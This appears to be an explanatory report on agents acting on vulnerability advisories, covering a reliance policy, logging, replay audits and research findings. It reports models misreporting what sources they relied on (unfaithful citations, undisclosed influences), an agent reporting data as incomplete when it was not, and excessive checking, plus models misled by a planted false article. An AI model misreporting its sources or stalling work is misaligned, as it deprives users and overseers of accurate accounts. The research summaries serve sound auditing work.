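| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

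Two smaller models answered almost none of the questions correctly, with or without the false article. People using the same search tool on 50 of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the correct answers could be found with that tool.

The agents hardly searched more when they came across the false article. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 tool calls without it and 6.61 with it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. In one example, at least four articles listed the maximum fine under an invented law as $2.5 million, while the false article listed it as $8.7 million and described the lower figure as a common mistake. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

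These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do much better. Shah and Ozgur also tested the false article only in the first position, so they could not separate the effect of its rank from that of its persuasive content. The result is still a reason not to let a model decide on its own when it has checked enough. The database tool can detect that two records conflict and require evidence from a second original source before it permits a risky action.

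A useful check also has to rely on something the submitter does not control, such as the package's published source code. The script attached to the imported quillparse advisory doesn't qualify, because the submitter wrote it. It could print "vulnerable" without testing anything, or it could be harmful itself. The agent should read the script before running it, and run it without credentials or network access. To avoid relying on the script's output, the agent should also put its own file outside the upload folder and check whether quillparse returns the contents.

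### A policy for acting, checking, asking and declining

An operator can turn this reasoning into a fixed policy. The one below is a proposal, and its boundaries are judgments.

| Record | Easily reversible action | Action that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, and the review covers the version in question | Act | Check that the project is affected, then act |
| Reviewed, but the software has changed since | Check if it is quick; otherwise act | Check; ask a person if the result is unclear |
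| Unreviewed, up to two months old | Act, but do not install a release less than three days old | Check, then ask a person |
| Unreviewed for longer, in a supported ecosystem | Check, then act if the check supports the record | Decline unless a check confirms the flaw; then ask a person |
| Unreviewed, outside the supported ecosystems | Same as for a new import | Check, then ask a person |
| An essential detail has proved false, or the CVE record is rejected | Decline | Decline |

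The policy treats old imports more cautiously because an analyst may have read and rejected them. Two weeks used to be long enough to assume this for advisories that came through the NVD, but in the recent comparison group from Segal and colleagues, 10% of the reviewed NVD advisories had waited more than 50 days. Two months is therefore a safer boundary, and an operator should adjust it if waiting times change again. Age matters less for packages outside the supported ecosystems, because GitHub normally doesn't review their advisories.

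Under this policy, the agent can respond to the imported quillparse advisory before GitHub reviews it. The advisory is less than two weeks old and lists no fixed version, so the agent cannot upgrade. It can temporarily switch off uploads if the operator allows it, and it can test version 2.4.1 in isolation. If the test confirms the flaw, the agent should ask a person before removing quillparse from the live service. It should never leave the project alone on the basis of the older advisory, because any conclusion that depends on a stale record needs to be checked again.

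When the agent asks a person, it should state the claim, the record's review status, the result of any check and the drawbacks of each option. The developer may also be able to get the advisory reviewed. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* invites users to report unreviewed advisories that affect supported packages. If the agent doesn't act on the record, it should still tell the developer that the record exists and why it didn't act.

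### The cost of too much caution

An agent that checks or asks about everything can do harm too. If it sends a person 50 questions a week and each takes ten minutes, the person loses more than eight hours. In the upgrade example, even a perfect answer is worth only 0.3 units, so asking is a waste unless the burden on the person is smaller than that. A person who gets many trivial questions may also start approving requests without reading them, so that questions about live systems provide little protection.

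More searching does not always help. Shah and Ozgur describe a case in which o1 made ten tool calls and then reported that the data was incomplete, although several articles contained the answer. In another, GPT-5 made 162 calls to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order. An agent that behaves this way with vulnerability records could keep reporting "cannot confirm" while an exposed service stays online.

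The operator can limit this by stopping the search when another check would cost more than it could save. In the removal example, a confirmation from the imperfect test raises the chance that the record is right from 70% to about 98%. A second, perfect check could then save at most 0.023 × 40, or about 0.9 units. If it costs more than that, the agent should stop checking and ask the person to approve the removal.

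## Auditing reliance after deployment

An operator that lets an agent act on records assumes that the tiers are as accurate as earlier checks suggested and that the agent follows the policy. Either assumption can fail after deployment, for example when a feed gets worse or a provider updates its model. To find out whether both still hold, the operator has to reconstruct individual decisions and check the records behind them.

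### What to log

The log has to contain what the agent saw at the time, because the database keeps changing. If GitHub withdraws the imported quillparse advisory next month, auditors won't be able to tell from the database alone why an agent switched off document uploads in December.

| What to store | Quillparse example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The user's question, the tool call and its filters | Nobody can tell whether the agent searched unreviewed advisories |
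| Each record as it then stood | The full text of QUILL-1 and QUILL-2 | A later edit hides what the agent read |
| Labels | Each advisory's tier, review status and dates | Nobody can tell whether the agent ignored a label or never received it |
| Answer | "Cannot confirm that 2.4.1 is safe", with confidence and citations | Nobody can compare the answer with a later run |
| Action | Uploads switched off, and who approved it | Nobody knows what to undo |
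| Configuration | Model version, instructions and tool definitions | A rerun may test a different agent |

The log should also include records that the agent received but did not use, and searches that found nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an entry such as "selected tool A" omits the alternatives and evidence available at the time. It also notes that stored documents can be large or confidential, so an operator has to decide how long to keep them. Storing each version of a record once and linking it to every decision that used it saves space. Storing only a hash is not enough because, as Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a hash can reveal that a value changed but not what it was before.

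Auditors need the links between stored items as much as the items themselves. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records of agents developing financial strategies. A language model acting as auditor had to find the exact location of requested evidence. It located all of the evidence when the files were organized by stage and linked, 43.2% with the same files without that organization, and 27.6% with only the final outputs. The researchers could replay all 44 decisions from the organized records and none from the other two versions.

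An agent's default logs may not last. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the files that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on disk. The most useful files were the session transcripts, which contain messages, reasoning and tool calls. But OpenClaw writes its runtime logs to the system's temporary folder, which many computers clear when they restart.

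### Why a citation does not show influence

A citation can be correct even if the record had no effect on the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on the source. As with SOAR, a model can answer from memory and then name a source that agrees.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed how easily a model's citations can change. They gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages per question and asked it to cite one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer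 but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

The citation moved for 9.1% to 14.8% of the sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of questions about other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan treat each move as a sign that the model was not citing what it had used. This interpretation may be too strong, because the added words gave the second passage a little real support. Still, the result shows that the model chose citations partly by matching words.

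The experiment also shows why an audit needs an unedited comparison. In another version, the researchers added the words to passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited those passages 100% of the time without the added words and 79% to 90% of the time with them. An auditor who saw only the second result might conclude that the words greatly increased citation.

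Asking the model what it relied on is not much better. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 frontier models trivia questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to name any information they had relied on. Nine models disclosed only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also said it had relied on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

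Training can make a model's statements about whether a suggestion influenced its answer more accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers, after correcting each statement to match what happened when they removed the suggestion. The model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing would score 0.50. They still recommend rerunning the model without each piece of information when the stakes are high.

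### Replaying a case without the record

"Replay" can mean two things, as *NovaFabric* (2026) explains. An auditor can reconstruct what happened from stored responses, or run the live model again on the stored inputs. Reconstruction shows what the agent did. Finding out whether a record influenced it takes a live run:

1. Restore the logged configuration and make the tools return their logged results.
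2. Run the unchanged case several times.
3. Remove one record, along with any copies, and run the case the same number of times.
4. Compare the answers, confidence, searches and actions.

As in the label-swap test, the unchanged runs in step 2 show how much the answers vary by chance. Zhou and colleagues reran each case four times without the source. They counted the source as influential if the model had first given the answer the source supported, then repeated it in at most one rerun. Suppose a record has no effect and the agent answers "vulnerable" half the time. This rule would then wrongly find influence in about 31% of the cases where the agent had first answered "vulnerable". With 20 reruns, the chance that at most a quarter give that answer is about 2%.

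The comparison has to include actions because runs with the same answer can involve different actions. Khatchadourian analyzed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks. On one task, three runs of Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, agreed on the decision in 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine" for a trade with a negative price, but only one called the tool that alerts a person. Some of the agreement may be artificial, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a decision in the output.

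Combining the removal test with the citations gives four possible results, which Faizan and Alharthi (2026) use in *ProvenAI*.

| | Removing the record changes the output | Removing it makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The agent used the record | The citation may be decorative |
| Not cited | The record had a hidden influence | No sign that the record mattered |

In the paper's example, about whether two film directors had the same nationality, one cited source had little effect on the output, while seven uncited sources changed it. Those seven may not have changed the answer, because the score also counts changes in wording. The cutoff for each question is also near the median, so about half the documents will usually count as influential.

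Testing ten records one at a time takes at least 11 runs, and many more with repeats. For this reason, Faizan and Alharthi skipped the test in their full evaluation of 7,405 questions. An auditor can save time by first removing all the imported records together. If nothing changes, it may not be necessary to test them individually.

Even a careful removal test can miss a record's influence. If two independent reports say that quillparse 2.4.1 is vulnerable, removing either one may leave the agent's answer unchanged, even though the agent relied on both. A record can also raise the agent's confidence without changing its answer. Removing a record may also lead the agent to make a new search that has no logged result. The auditor then has to either run that search on an old copy of the database or stop the replay.

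### What LMLineage's weights mean

A cheaper approach is to compare the text of the answer with the text of the records. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *LMLineage*. It runs beside the agent and does not call the model again. For each sentence in an answer, it works as follows:

1. It finds the passage in each input document whose words best match the sentence.
2. It measures how similar the sentence and each passage are in meaning.
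3. It picks the document with the most similar passage.
4. It multiplies the similarity by the document's starting confidence, which is normally 1, to get the document's weight. The rest goes to the model's own knowledge.

If the similarity is 0.72, the document gets a weight of 72% and the model gets the remaining 28%, which does not measure the model's knowledge.

Hou and colleagues tested LMLineage on three models' answers to ten Chinese-language questions. It identified the correct type of source (the user's prompt, the web or the model's own knowledge) for 72.5% of sentences on average. Comparing every answer sentence with every input sentence was slower and only 49.7% accurate. A web page may contain thousands of sentences and a prompt only two or three, so the best match was often on the web page by chance. LMLineage was 55% to 63% accurate on longer sessions that the researchers assembled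 from the same cases.

The weights were poor indicators of the correct source type. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 45 to 47 percentage points, compared with about 18 points for the simpler question of whether a sentence came from any input. So a weight of 72% does not mean there was a 72% chance that the system picked the right source. The accuracy test did not measure whether the system could distinguish two sources of the same type, such as two advisories.

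A high weight shows that a sentence resembles a passage the agent received, but not that the passage caused it, since the model might have written the same thing without the passage. A passage can also cause a sentence that more closely resembles a different passage. For example, the imported quillparse advisory could lead an agent to answer "I cannot confirm that this version is safe", which may resemble the reviewed advisory more closely.

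LMLineage is still useful for choosing what to test. On a graphics processor, it took about a second per turn in the longer sessions. An auditor could use it to pick the two or three most likely records and then replay the case without them.

### An Icelandic test of archive and web sources

An audit also has to check whether the sources should have been used. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The researchers tested the service before its public relaunch, as Iceland prepared for an August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the EU.

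The researchers used a language model to write 287 questions covering the public debate. The system, which used Google's Gemini models, answered each question twice, once from an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013, and once from open web search. The archive resembles a curated tier, and the web a very large unreviewed one.

Five reviewers made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as accuracy and readability, and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

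| | Web search | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 187 | 262 |
| Answers with a flagged source | 35% | 6% |
| Permitted reasons for a flag | Untrustworthy or irrelevant | Outdated |
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 91.5% | 48.5% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if the question was answered | 72% | 87% |

The reviewers judged the two kinds of source by different criteria, so the 35% and 6% are not a fair comparison of trustworthiness. They could not flag an archive article as untrustworthy or a web page as outdated. The web figure is still informative by itself. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, the reviewers most often objected to partisan outlets and opinion pieces. Each web answer cited almost six sources on average, so the flags covered only about 10% of the citations.

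The archive's main weakness was coverage. It stopped in 2013, so it had little on recent events. Of the 179 questions reviewed in both versions, web search alone answered 82 and the archive alone answered 8. When an archive answer failed to address the question, the reason given was usually that the archive did not have enough information. For a public service, admitting that gap is better than guessing.

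Fluent writing was a weak sign of good sources. Reviewers said that 73% of the web answers with a flagged source read well in Icelandic, compared with 83% of those without one. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that fluency "carried no signal" about the sources, because this difference and similar ones were not statistically significant. That is a little too strong, since flagged answers also did slightly worse on answering the question, staying in scope and avoiding invented facts, and a larger study might find a weak link. The reviewers' overall judgment was more useful. They considered 47% of the flagged answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others.

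The web version's instructions included a list of trusted domains. The researchers had the system answer the questions with and without the list. Including it raised the share of citations to listed domains from 12% to 21%, so about four in five citations still went elsewhere. An unlisted site is not necessarily a bad source, and the reviewers did not check these citations. But the result shows that an operator who wants an agent to use only certain sources should enforce this in the search tool, not in the prompt.

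Small technical changes also affected which sources the model cited. The version that reviewers assessed never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 web answers. In the prompt test, the same model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The main differences were that the prompt test required citations in a structured format and that the two sets of answers were produced a few days apart. An operator should therefore repeat an audit after changing the output format, even if the model and instructions stay the same.

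The reviewers were paid social science students (one undergraduate, three master's students and one doctoral student) with knowledge of European affairs. They could see which answers came from the archive. Only 18% of the answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers. Each flag is therefore usually one informed person's opinion, and another group of reviewers might have flagged sources at a different rate.

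### Audits of other search and research agents

Other audits have found that working links to relevant pages do not guarantee accurate citations. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports from web searches. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found a similar range, 40% to 80%, for public search and research systems.

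The lower figures may be partly due to the method. Onweller and colleagues assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, so a claim could fail even if the page was not cited to support it. They also counted a claim as a failure when the judging model was uncertain.

The models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to search more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims their citations supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may do better, but an operator should audit long tasks separately from short ones.

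As with Wikidata's references, a page can support a claim and still be a poor source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited four AI search engines and found that about 16% of the sources they cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated. The audit did not establish that those pages were wrong.

An audit's result can also depend on how it measures source quality. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the sources in Google's AI summaries with those on the first page of ordinary results. Two measures based on ratings of news sites scored the summaries' sources higher. A third, based on links between news sites, scored the ordinary results slightly higher, but that difference was not statistically significant. An operator should therefore choose the criteria for a good source before looking at the results.

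### Measuring each tier's error rate

To measure how accurate a tier is, an operator should take a random sample of its records and have experts check them. For two tiers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of records needed from each tier is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For error rates of 5% and 15%, this gives

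7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 137

or about 140 records per tier. At half an hour per record, checking both tiers would take about 140 hours.

This sample can show that one tier has a higher error rate, but it does not measure either rate precisely. If 7 of 140 curated records are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 10%. If 21 of 140 imports are wrong, it could be from 10% to 22%. An operator whose policy depends on a threshold within one of these ranges needs a larger sample.

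The operator should sample each tier separately. Otherwise the sample may include too few records from a small tier, as happened with the gold tier in HEG-TKG's audit. The experts should not see the tier labels, and two of them should check some of the same records so that the operator can measure how often they disagree.

A random sample of records can also miss errors in the ones agents look up most. Suppose 5% of a tier's 10,000 records are wrong, but 100 records account for half of all lookups and 20% of those 100 are wrong. If the other lookups are spread evenly over the remaining records, about 12% of lookups will return a wrong record. The operator should therefore also sample from the log of lookups to estimate how often agents get a wrong record.

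### Why complaints give the wrong picture

Checking only the answers that users complain about is cheaper, but users are less likely to notice a missed flaw than a needless patch.

Complaint counts can make one tier look much worse than another even when both cause the same number of errors. Suppose imported and reviewed advisories each lead to 100 wrong answers out of 1,000. The imports cause 90 false alarms and 10 missed flaws, while the reviewed advisories, many of them stale, cause 10 false alarms and 90 missed flaws. If users report 30% of the false alarms and 2% of the missed flaws, the operator will receive about 27 complaints about imports and 5 about reviewed advisories, a more than fivefold difference.

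Readers can fail to report poor sources because they have little reason to check the sources behind a fluent, relevant answer. The operator should still investigate every complaint, since each may reveal a serious fault, but should calculate error rates from a random sample.

### When a record is later corrected

Correcting a record does not correct the answers that relied on it. Science has the same problem with retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports on a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. A citation database contained 397 of them, and other works had cited 212 of those (53%) a year or more after the retraction. Some of these works may have cited a paper to criticize it, which the researchers could not reliably check.

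Agents can repeat the mistake by relying on saved conclusions. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated long chats in which an agent checked items such as software packages before publishing them. In one example, a package that depended on a model signed with a security key passed its check. Many sessions later, a notice announced that the key had been revoked. The notice did not mention the package, so the agent's saved note that the package had passed stayed unchanged.

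An agent that remembered checks as separate facts published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on. When the agent also stored what each check depended on, and withdrew the result if any part failed, the figure fell to 0.3%. It also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that rechecked everything.

This worked only when the memory had recorded the links. When users described the dependencies in a different session from the check, the memory lacked some links, and the agent published 9.4% to 22.1% of the failing items. Discarding every saved result after any failure was about as safe as using complete links, but required 32% more checks. Those extra checks may be worthwhile for an operator with incomplete links.

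With good logs, an operator can respond to a correction in five steps:

1. Stop the tool from returning the old version, and withdraw any saved notes that depend on it.
2. Find every answer for which the agent received the old version, whether or not the agent cited it.
3. Start with the answers that led to actions still in effect, such as a package that is still installed.
4. Replay those cases with the corrected record.
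5. If the answer or action changes, tell the user and undo the action where possible.

Suppose GitHub adds version 2.4.1 to the affected versions in the reviewed quillparse advisory. The urgent cases are the projects that an agent left on 2.4.1 because it had read the advisory before the change. If GitHub instead withdraws the imported advisory as false, the urgent cases are the projects where uploads are still disabled. A project that replaced quillparse may have no reason to return to it.

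A new record can make an old answer wrong. If an agent searched for a package last month and found nothing, the operator has no record to trace its answer back to. The operator has to compare new records with the logged searches, including those that returned nothing, to find the developers who need a warning.

Ordinary memory systems do not automatically withdraw every item affected by a change to a source or tool. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six such systems after a source had been deleted or corrected, or a tool had changed. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected summaries, saved results and procedures remained available to the agent. Their own system first withdraws every affected item, then rebuilds some and restores those that pass a check. If every item is linked to the sources and tools it depends on, this leaves no outdated items in use, but it also removes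 useful ones. In one test, the system restored only 45.1% of potentially repairable items after corrections.

*MemTX* (2026) describes a system that reverses an agent's actions where it can and records the rest as irreversible. The system decides in advance which tools' actions are reversible, so it can be wrong about an action such as a refund, which someone can cancel only until the payment settles. When a correction arrives, the operator should therefore check which actions can still be reversed and give the rest to a person.
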